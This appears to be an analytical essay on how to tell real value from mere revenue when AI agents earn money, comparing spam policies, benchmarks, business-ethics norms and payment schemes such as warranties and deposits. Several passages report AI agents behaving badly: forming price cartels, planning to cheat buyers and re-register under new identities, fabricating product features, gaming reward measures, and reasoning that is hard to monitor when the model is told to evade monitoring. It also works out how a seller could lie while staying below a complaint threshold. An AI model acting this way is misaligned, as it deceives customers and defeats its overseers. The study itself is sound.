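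Google now defines scaled content abuse as generating many pages "for the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings and not helping users". It says such content is typically unoriginal and provides "little to no value to users, no matter how it's created". Its examples include using generative AI to make many pages or stitching together other people's pages without adding value, and spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are.

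A large network can be legitimate under this policy. According to Rijo, Google has never published a page count or publishing rate that breaks the rule. Ten thousand snow forecasts for places that had none would pass, but the redundant network fails. "Adding value" in the examples implies a comparison with what is already on the web, so the policy comes closer to testing for value creation than a test of payment does.

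"Primary purpose" is the harder part. It depends on whether the publisher expects to earn by helping readers or by ranking well without helping them. Wanting money can't be enough, since that would condemn nearly every commercial site. Google accepts pages that earn referral fees if they offer something of their own, such as original reviews, product tests or price comparisons.

Publishers occasionally state their purpose outright. In late 2023 the marketer Jake Ward described an "SEO heist" for a start-up called Causal. According to Rijo, Ward exported the list of pages on Exceljet, a site of spreadsheet tutorials, and used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics. For an agent, the nearest equivalents to such a statement are its instructions and its written reasoning. An instruction such as "Turn $300 into as much money as possible" mentions neither rankings nor readers. Written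 reasoning can reveal more, but it isn't always reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests where it was told to evade monitoring. An agent may also write that a page will help readers simply because people usually write that about web pages.

Conduct is probably better evidence. Google already relies on it in another policy, on outside content placed on a well-known site to benefit from that site's search ranking. Reviewers look at whether the design and quality match the rest of the site, who claims authorship, and whether nearly the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is necessary or sufficient. For an agent, reviewers could look at whether it read the existing search results before writing, dropped questions that already had good answers, and ever fixed an error that wasn't reducing its traffic.

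An operator can also test an agent in a way that would be impossible with a human publisher, by starting two copies from the same point. The first copy chooses from 100 topics with equal expected traffic and advertising rates, where half already have good pages and half have none. An agent that aims to help readers should mostly choose topics without good pages. If it chooses evenly, readers' needs aren't affecting its choices. The second copy gets the same list, but with double the advertising rate for topics that already have good pages. If most of its choices move to those topics, income is driving them. This shows what the agent responds to, but not whether it has intentions in the human sense. The result could still mislead if the agent recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

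Judging purpose correctly can still lead to the wrong conclusion about value. Suppose a volunteer who wants to help gardeners has an agent publish 5,000 pages of advice that is already on the web. The purpose is good, but the pages create no value. Google may demote them anyway. Rijo notes that the guidelines for people who rate Google's results call for the lowest rating for sites full of mass-produced, valueless pages, even if it isn't clear how they were made. The policy also applies only to "many pages". If a thousand people each have an agent publish five redundant recipes, the web gains 5,000 useless pages, and perhaps nobody has broken the rule.

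The policy covers only what appears in Google Search, so it doesn't apply to an honest sale by email. Google's separate rule against scams would cover the fraudulent report if the agent sold it through a web page.

### Work that a client would accept

When an agent works for a client, the client can inspect the work. Two well-known benchmarks use a version of this inspection as their test and attach a price to each task.

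*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, such as floor plans, product animations and web games. The freelancers reported what they had earned for each project or estimated a fair price, and the average was $633. Evaluators compared an agent's version with the professional's and decided, by a majority of three, whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned work.

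*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. For a subset of 220, experts in each occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work by people and AI models. Each task's price is the estimated hours of work multiplied by the occupation's median wage, not an actual payment. At $40 an hour, a seven-hour report is therefore valued at $280, regardless of how much anyone benefits from it.

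Agents have improved on both the Remote Labor Index and GDPval. When the Remote Labor Index launched, the best agent completed 2.5% of its projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported the update in July with a slightly higher top score of 16.1%. Newer models would probably score higher. When GDPval launched, experts rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us*, put the top score at 74% by February. OpenAI left GDPval out of its published results for GPT-6 Astra in September. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, a third-party version led by Claude Opus 5.5, ranks models against one another, so its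 scores don't show how often an expert would accept the work.

Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure of how much AI cuts the cost of the whole set of projects, which they call autoflation:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) / Σ H

H is the freelancer's price for a project, and A is the cost of the cheapest AI attempt that succeeds. If every attempt fails, A is infinite and the client pays H. An agent that does a $200 project for $10 saves $190. This saving is much closer to value creation than the agent's revenue, because it compares the agent's cost with what the client would otherwise have paid.

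It still overstates the gain in two ways. Part of the freelancer's price is profit, so part of the saving is a transfer from the freelancer to the client. The formula also ignores the cost of failed attempts. In the latest tests, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each success would have cost about $949 in computing once failures were counted, well above the average project price. The testers set the limit high enough that most attempts should have cost less than $150.

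The client's judgement is fairly good evidence of benefit in an ordinary commission, if the client looks closely. One project called for a redesigned bathroom, with a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A client who checked only the picture might have paid. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. Brand and Burnham point out that we also know little about how far the human graders on either benchmark judge work as paying customers would, rather than by superficial features.

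A professional standard rejects some work that creates value, such as the rough translation of a leaflet on crop disease.

The opposite mistake matters more for spam. The Remote Labor Index leaves out SEO because its results take time to judge, and content writing because AI can already do much of it, so it has no projects in the kettle network's line of business. Adding some wouldn't help much, because the client for 5,000 redundant pages is the site's owner, not the reader. The owner wants pages that rank and carry adverts, so a reasonable owner would accept the work and perhaps order more.

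### Two norms from business ethics

The problem of people outside the deal is much older than AI agents, and business ethics has two well-known answers to it. In a 1970 essay in the *New York Times Magazine*, Milton Friedman argued that the responsibility of a business is to increase its profits within the rules of the game, by which he meant "open and free competition without deception or fraud". The essay was about what managers owe to a company's owners, and Friedman thought that executives who spent the owners' money on social causes were in effect taxing them.

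As a test of an agent's income, Friedman's norm allows the honest sale and excludes the fraud. It also excludes the price cartels that some models formed in Andon Labs' simulations, since those weren't open competition. But it allows the redundant page, which is legal and deceives nobody. Friedman recognised that businesses can harm outsiders, but mostly left it to governments to change the rules, and few have made rules about such pages. If the rules of the game include Google's policies, the norm correctly excludes the redundant network, but only because those policies already prohibit it.

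The philosopher Joseph Heath sets a stricter norm in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). Heath argues that firms are allowed to pursue profit because competition for it tends to supply what people want at low cost. This holds only under certain conditions, roughly those of the first welfare theorem described earlier, and when any of them fails, so does the usual defence of profit-seeking. Heath concludes that firms shouldn't take advantage of market failures, even legally, for example by pushing costs onto outsiders or exploiting what customers don't know.

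The redundant network does both. Readers can't judge a page until they have opened it, and the time they lose doesn't appear in the network's accounts. The useful page is in the same imperfect market, but it earns money by giving readers what they hoped to find, so Heath's norm allows it.

The norm is less clear when redundant pages are just as quick to read as the old ones, so that the network only takes income from other sites. Economists don't normally call it a market failure when one business takes another's customers. Spending real resources to compete for a fixed prize does seem to be a failure of its own kind, but an agent would need to know that the prize was fixed before it could apply the norm.

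A strict reading also excludes some good work. Suppose an agent spends $2,000 working out how to repair a discontinued boiler and sells the manual for $30 to 200 people who would each have paid $50. The agent makes a profit of $4,000 and the buyers together gain $4,000. Another copy costs almost nothing, so the agent can charge $30 only because it has no competitors, which is a market failure. If it could charge only the cost of a copy, it would not have written the manual. Heath's defenders could reply that copyright law allows such prices to encourage people to write manuals. That is a good reply, but it means an agent also needs to know which market failures it may profit from.

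Avoiding one market failure doesn't guarantee a benefit either. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when several conditions for an efficient market fail, restoring only one can make things worse. For example, breaking up a cartel of polluting factories may lower prices but increase pollution. Heath's norm is still the most useful of these tests for writing new rules, because it explains why the redundant page is a problem. An agent would find it harder to use when deciding whether to publish a particular page.

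### The same four cases under each test

The redundant page is the hardest of the four cases for these tests. It passes Friedman's norm, the forecasting question and the client's approval, because none of them depends on the page's effect on the reader. In the table's benchmark row, the client is whoever commissions the work. The Google row is based on the assumption that the redundant network exists mainly to rank in search results.

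| Test | Honest sale | Useful ad-funded page | Redundant ad-funded page | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Creates value?* | *Yes* | *Yes* | *No* | *No* |
| Automaton's second law | Passes | Passes | Passes on payment, fails on spam | Fails |
| Manifold's question | Passes | Passes | Passes | Unclear |
| Google's spam policies | Not covered | Passes | Fails | Fails if sold through a web page |
| Benchmarks' client or expert standard | Passes if as good as a professional's | Passes if the site owner would accept it | Passes if the site owner would accept it | Fails if the judge notices |
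| Friedman's norm | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Heath's norm | Passes | Passes | Fails if readers lose time | Fails |

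## Paying for benefit instead of sales

Written rules leave an agent to judge its own work, often when it could earn more by bending the rules. The alternative is to change what it gets paid for. A seller might have to put down a deposit that it loses if a claim proves false, or wait to be paid until the customer reports a good result. No scheme can pay for benefit directly, because benefit depends on what would have happened otherwise. Each scheme replaces revenue with another proxy for benefit, so it matters how easily an agent can fake that proxy.

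### Ratings and warranties

Online shops already use customer ratings so that sellers who cheat lose later sales. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works when both the sellers and the buyers are AI agents, all using GPT-4o. In each round, sellers chose whether to make high- or low-quality goods and which quality to advertise. Buyers saw the advertised quality, the seller's past ratings and a price fixed by the platform. They learned the real quality only after paying.

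An honest sale earned the seller $4 on a high-quality item and $1 on a low-quality one. Passing off a low-quality item as a high-quality one earned the seller $6 and left the buyer $4 worse off. The buyer would have been $1 better off buying that item at its honest price, so the lie moved $5 from buyer to seller without increasing their combined gain.

With ratings alone, about 13% of sales were counterfeit. When the researchers asked sellers about their plans, all of them intended to cheat near the end of the game, when bad ratings could no longer hurt them. About 63% of answers showed an intention to return under a new identity. Human sellers do something similar. Lei and colleagues cite a finding that negative feedback on eBay sellers rises 44% before they leave the site.

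In a second market, sellers could also offer a warranty on an item by placing money in escrow, which means that the platform holds it. For high-quality goods the amount was $8. A buyer who suspected a lie could challenge it for $1 and would receive the $8 if the item wasn't as advertised. A lying seller who lost a challenge was then $2 down, and the buyer was $3 up. If p is the chance of a challenge, lying under a warranty beats honest high-quality work only when

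6 − 8p > 4

so it stops paying once more than a quarter of deceived buyers complain. The results, averaged over five runs, were:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | 776 | 1,485 |
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Counterfeit sales | 46 | 14 |

Buyers and sellers together gained 55% more with warranties, a much better sign of value creation than higher profit alone.

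Warranties gave less protection in one of three further tests, in which sellers received messages about rising platform fees, debts or a price war. With warranties, counterfeit sales averaged zero after the messages about fees and one after those about debts. After the price-war messages they averaged eight, close to the ten with ratings alone. The researchers explain this by saying that a price war squeezes margins and makes honesty less attractive. But the platform kept prices fixed, so the messages described a squeeze that didn't happen. Counterfeit sales under ratings alone were also far lower in these tests than the 46 in the main experiment, where sellers couldn't send messages. Each version was run five times, so the direction of the main result is more reliable than its size.

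An agent can get around a warranty by not offering one, or by promising only things that are true but useless. The kettle network could safely guarantee that its instructions work. A warranty therefore deals with the fraudulent report from the earlier cases but not with the redundant page.

It also requires somebody to establish the facts, which a platform often can't do. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty that uses only complaints. Their AI merchants wrote listings for real products and could invent features to outdo rivals. Even with an instruction to be honest, fabrication rates under competitive pressure ran from 63% to 80%. After each round, the platform reduced a merchant's reputation, and so its later sales, by:

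penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the complaint rate, τ is the rate the platform forgives, r is the merchant's reputation from 0 to 1, and c and λ set the severity of the penalty. The platform forgives some complaints because some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The penalty rises with reputation because buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely and so catch fewer of its lies. With the researchers' λ of about 3.6, a top-rated merchant loses 4.6 times as much reputation as a bottom-rated one for the same excess complaints.

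Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty with no forgiveness. But the penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants fabricated. They cut back only when the researchers also gave them a short note after their rating fell, telling them to watch their sales and reconsider their behavior. When the note stayed in memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in two open models and by 17 and 34 points in GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A merchant's owner would have to add such a note, and an owner who profits from the fabrication has little reason to. Newer models might connect the penalty to their fabrication without a note.

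A careful liar can also stay just below the forgiven rate. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and the platform forgives 7.5%. The share of buyers that a seller can mislead without any penalty is then:

f = 0.025 / (share of misled buyers who complain − 0.05)

If 60% of misled buyers complain, a seller can mislead about 4.5% of its buyers and keep its reputation. If only 10% complain, it can mislead half of them, and at 7.5% it can mislead everybody. The models that Yang and colleagues told to exploit the reputation system's forgiveness lied far too much and lost their reputations, but a model that better calculated how much it could lie would keep its reputation. Hardly anybody files a complaint about losing 20 seconds on a spam page about kettles, so a penalty that depends on complaints would do little about SEO spam.

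### Paying later, and by results

One simple change would be for an advertising network to hold a new site's income for three months and pay nothing if the search engine removed the site as spam during that time. The kettle network would then lose all its income if a spam update caught it in the third month. The agent would be working for the search engine's approval instead of for clicks. This helps only as far as the spam filter is accurate, and honest publishers would also have to wait for their money.

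Payment can also depend on the result. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that charging for AI by the token can encourage wordiness, while a flat subscription can encourage a provider to save money by lowering quality. Paying for measured outcomes would avoid both problems. But if a few large firms dominate the market, only customers with enough bargaining power may be able to get such terms.

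The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group co-founded by Joe Edelman, wants to give ordinary buyers that power by pooling them. Its June 2025 proposal, *Market Intermediaries*, uses car repair as an example. An AI system interviews car owners about what they want, such as a car that lasts or one that looks good. It groups owners with similar cars or needs and invites repair shops to bid for the whole group. It shares out the work according to the bids and the shops' past results. Later it finds out how the cars are running and pays the shops accordingly, with loans or insurance to support them while they wait.

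Each bid includes a floor price, paid whatever happens, and a ceiling price, paid for a good result. Suppose a shop can bid either $200–$400 or $100–$500. If p is its chance of success, its expected payment in dollars is 200 + 200p from the narrow range and 100 + 400p from the wide one. The wide range pays better when p is above one half, so the shop's choice suggests whether it thinks it is more likely to succeed than fail.

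Some industries already use contracts like this. Airlines buy engine maintenance by the flying hour, some insurers pay health providers according to how healthy their patients are, and cloud computing contracts tie payment to how often the service is running. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, these contracts work where the outcome is easy to quantify and cheap to assess, and where both sides start with similar information. It expects AI interviewers to make such contracts possible for vaguer outcomes. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, Edelman imagines an intermediary that bundles 10,000 people who use Anthropic's Claude for personal growth, then offers Anthropic more than the usual price if they do well and less if they don't.

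The Meaning Alignment Institute planned to try the idea on 200 people in 2025. Its funding proposal, *LLM Market Intermediaries*, describes how an AI would interview each participant and spend $100 on social events for them. The organisers would get the money only if participants reported a meaningful and positive experience. A staff member wrote on the page for the institute's *AI-driven market alternatives for a post-AGI world* that the project was funded and early results would come soon. In August 2025, *Looking for testers for a Social App* asked for volunteers to try an app about friendship and said the contracts would follow once the app worked well. In April 2026, the institute's list of posts contained no results from the trial. For now, the evidence on paying for benefit comes from aircraft engines and data centres, where success is much easier to define than in friendship.

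The planned trial would also have been hard to interpret. The comparison group was to spend its own money, so participants might have been happier just because they got $100 of free outings. Participants would also have had little reason to judge the organisers strictly, because a grant was paying the organisers. The institute acknowledged that 200 people might not include anyone trying to game the system.

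At a larger scale, somebody would game the measure. The institute mentions the risk that a repair shop could bribe customers to report that their cars run well. The shop could also turn away old cars. A reader of the proposal similarly pointed out that a gym can't make its members turn up, so it may not want its pay to depend on their health. Averaging over thousands of members evens out bad luck, but the gym would still prefer fit members to unfit ones. Paying for improvement instead of final health would help, provided the intermediary can predict how each member would have done without the gym.

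### When checking costs more than writing

All these schemes need somebody to find out what an agent's work was worth. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this will become the scarce input as AI makes the work itself cheap. They compare two costs for each task:

cost to automate = difficulty / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth appears / expert's experience

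The first cost falls as computing and recorded knowledge grow. The second depends on people and on how long mistakes take to appear, from milliseconds for some programming errors to years for an investment in a start-up. Experience helps an expert foresee the outcome but also raises their wage. If an expert with twice the experience charges three times as much, verification becomes 50% more expensive.

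A firm has reason to automate a task when that costs less than a human worker, and to verify the result when that costs less than the firm is willing to spend on checking. If a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, the firm has reason to automate it and leave the output unchecked. Catalini and colleagues call some of this output "counterfeit utility". It passes automated tests, meets targets and brings in revenue, but does not do what people wanted it to do. One of their examples is a teaching program that scores well for helpfulness because it gives pupils the answers. Measured output rises, but the program uses up real resources and the pupils learn less.

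The kettle network fits this description. Checking all 5,000 pages would cost $6,250, about seven times what the network earned, if a person paid $15 an hour spent five minutes on each.

Using another AI as the checker is much cheaper, but it may miss the same errors. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% get past both, but if they miss exactly the same errors, 10% still get through. This is a practical concern, since the automated judge in the Remote Labor Index tests was lenient.

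The argument is probably too pessimistic about people. The formula treats waiting time as if an expert had to be paid until the result was known, but a person descaling a kettle can do something else while waiting. The paper notes that some answers, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to find. Its cost curves are also theoretical and not based on measured verification costs. Its prediction that firms will skip checks that mainly protect other people is more convincing. More checking isn't automatically better either, since owners in Pinter's model overestimate what they will gain from it once everyone else does it too.

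Catalini and colleagues attribute the shortage of checking partly to firms not being liable for all the harm their agents cause. In their model, a firm that pays for only a tenth of that harm stops spending on checks once another dollar would prevent less than $10 of harm. They recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance, so that the people who deploy agents pay for more of the harm.

### Charges and deposits

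A charge on volume is a simpler way to do this. Economists call a charge that matches the harm to outsiders a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. It suits unwanted email fairly well, because each message takes about the same amount of its recipient's time. If that is ten seconds, worth about 4 cents at $15 an hour, then a sender charged 4 cents per message would pay 80 cents to reach 20 likely customers and $40,000 to reach a million strangers.

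Web pages are harder to charge for because some do harm and others help. For example, two networks might each have 5,000 pages, $900 in revenue and $300 in costs. One is the kettle network, and the other publishes snow forecasts for places that had none. Under the first scheme, each publisher pays 15 cents a page. Under the second, each puts down a deposit of 20 cents a page, or $1,000. A reviewer checks 50 random pages from each network and fails those that add nothing to what is already online. If 10% of the checked pages fail, the publisher loses 10% of its deposit. The reviewer fails 48 of the kettle pages and, by mistake, two of the forecasts.

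| Publisher's profit | Kettle pages | Snow forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No scheme | $600 | $600 |
| Charge of 15 cents a page | −$150 | −$150 |
| Deposit with a random check | −$360 | $560 |

The charge shuts down both networks, while the deposit shuts down only the redundant one. Checking 50 pages costs $62.50 instead of $6,250, because the risk of losing the deposit also discourages junk on pages that nobody checks. A charge could still be worthwhile where almost everything published in bulk is junk, but it does the most damage to useful pages with small audiences.

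The deposit works like the $8 escrow, except that the reviewer answers a different question. It deters spam only if the expected loss exceeds the profit from spam. Here the deposit must exceed $625, which would keep out our original agent, which had only $300, but also an honest newcomer with the same amount. An insurer could put up the money for publishers it trusts, although Catalini and colleagues expect such guarantees to concentrate business in a few large firms.

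An agent could publish good pages, wait for its deposit to be returned and then replace them with junk, so reviewers would have to hold some of the money for longer or check the pages again. Splitting its network among fifty names wouldn't help the agent unless small publishers were exempt. A commenter on the Meaning Alignment Institute's proposal argued that raising the cost of harmful activity can correct a market, but that somebody has to observe the harm, settle disputes and enforce the payments. The search engine is in the best position to do this for web pages, and it would gain considerable power over publishers.

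### Markets built around a shared goal

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing markets for AI agents. The agents would trade in their own currency, partly separated from the ordinary economy so that a crash in their markets would do less damage outside. In one version, called a mission economy, public bodies would agree on a goal, such as reducing plastic pollution, and the market would reward agents for contributing to it. If one agent's answer relied on a second agent's work, and the second relied on a third's, credit would pass back along the chain according to how useful each contribution was.

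They also suggest giving every user's agent the same budget to bid for shared resources such as computing power and data. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division of goods fair if nobody preferred someone else's share to their own. Equal budgets would reduce a problem with measuring benefit in dollars, because the tenant with $50 left until payday could outbid the rich sofa buyer if the tenant's agent judged the question about the deposit more urgent.

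Agents would build up signed digital records of completed work, which regulators could revoke. Some benefits would require proof that a real, unique person stood behind the account, so that one operator couldn't open a thousand accounts and collect a budget for each.

The paper makes a proposal but doesn't test it with an experiment. Smaller designed markets do exist, however. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a system at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which agents bid for the chance to act and gain or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. The researchers applied it to tasks in mathematics, finance, scientific research and hardware design. It is usually easier to judge whether an agent has helped with such a task than whether it has helped a society.

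Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Agents may hack a mission's rewards or deceive whoever awards them. More capable agents may bid better even with equal budgets, and people without agents need some other way to be heard. A badly chosen mission can do harm elsewhere, for example if environmental targets hold back poor countries. A mission to improve health information that paid for each question answered would reward agents for publishing thousands of redundant pages about headaches. An agent could also insert itself into other agents' chains of work and collect credit for passing messages along.

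### Which measures are harder to fake

| Scheme | What it rewards | Who measures it | A cheap way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint penalty | Few complaints | Platform | Harm people too slightly for them to complain |
| Warranty | Claims that survive a challenge | Buyer and platform | Promise things that are true but useless |
| Delayed payment | Staying in search results | Search engine | Learn what the filter misses |
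| Payment by outcome | Good reports from customers | Intermediary | Bribe customers or pick easy ones |
| Human verification | Work that passes inspection | Hired expert | Polish what the expert looks at |
| Charge on volume | Publishing less | Platform | Put more junk in each item |
| Deposit | Passing a random check | Reviewer | Replace the pages afterwards |
| Mission market | Progress on a chosen measure | Mission's organisers | Raise the measure without serving the goal |

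The warranty is probably the hardest to exploit for the claims it covers. It concerns a specific fact, the buyer who checks it has a financial reason to do so, and a seller caught lying loses more than they gained from the lie. Customer reports cover far more of what people care about, but they are easier to influence because no fact settles whether an evening was meaningful. In general, answers to narrower questions are harder to fake but leave out more.

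A randomised comparison would come closest to measuring value creation. A search engine could hide an agent's page from a random half of searchers and pay the agent according to how much sooner the other half found what they needed. The redundant page would earn about nothing however many visits it got, because searchers who never saw it would do just as well. An agent would find it hard to raise its score with ranking tricks alone, but it could still do so with a quick, confident wrong answer that left people satisfied, like the page with the wrong dose of children's medicine. A warranty for accuracy would make that risky. Even together, the comparison and the warranty would miss some slow effects, such as the closure of the site that the page was copied from.

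### Cost, privacy, delay and authority

Measuring benefit can easily cost more than the benefit is worth. The Meaning Alignment Institute asked for $185,000 to run a trial in which the AI would spend $20,000. Most of the $185,000 was for building and studying the system, so a later version should be much cheaper per person. But a visit to a kettle page brings in only half a cent, so interviewing every visitor would cost far more than the visits earn. The best solution is to interview a sample. A $5 interview with one visitor in 10,000 adds a twentieth of a cent to the cost of each visit, which is a tenth of the revenue.

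Privacy is a bigger problem for payment by outcome than for the other schemes. The planned trial would have recorded what participants found meaningful, where they felt unfulfilled, and details of their finances and the people close to them. The institute's safeguard is to use audited non-profits that compete for users as intermediaries, but an audited organisation can still suffer a data breach. A warranty only requires the buyer to say what was wrong with the product, which is a good reason to use one wherever the main risk is a false claim.

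Delayed payment is hardest on agents that have to cover their own costs. A new agent on iLands can last two to six weeks without income, while a repair contract might not settle for six months. Loans could cover the gap, but a lender would need its own estimate of the work's quality. Floor prices help because the agent receives part of the money at once, but a larger floor leaves the agent with less to lose from poor work.

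Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as a good outcome. Edelman and colleagues hope that thick models of value will let people define it for themselves, and the institute adds that dissatisfied users could move to another intermediary. This is a reasonable answer for people who chose to join, but it doesn't help a publisher whose deposit depends on a dominant search engine, or a citizen who disagrees with a public mission. Letting the publisher appeal to an independent reviewer would give it some protection, but would require more checking. Measurement can't settle the citizen's disagreement, because it is about what the goal should be.
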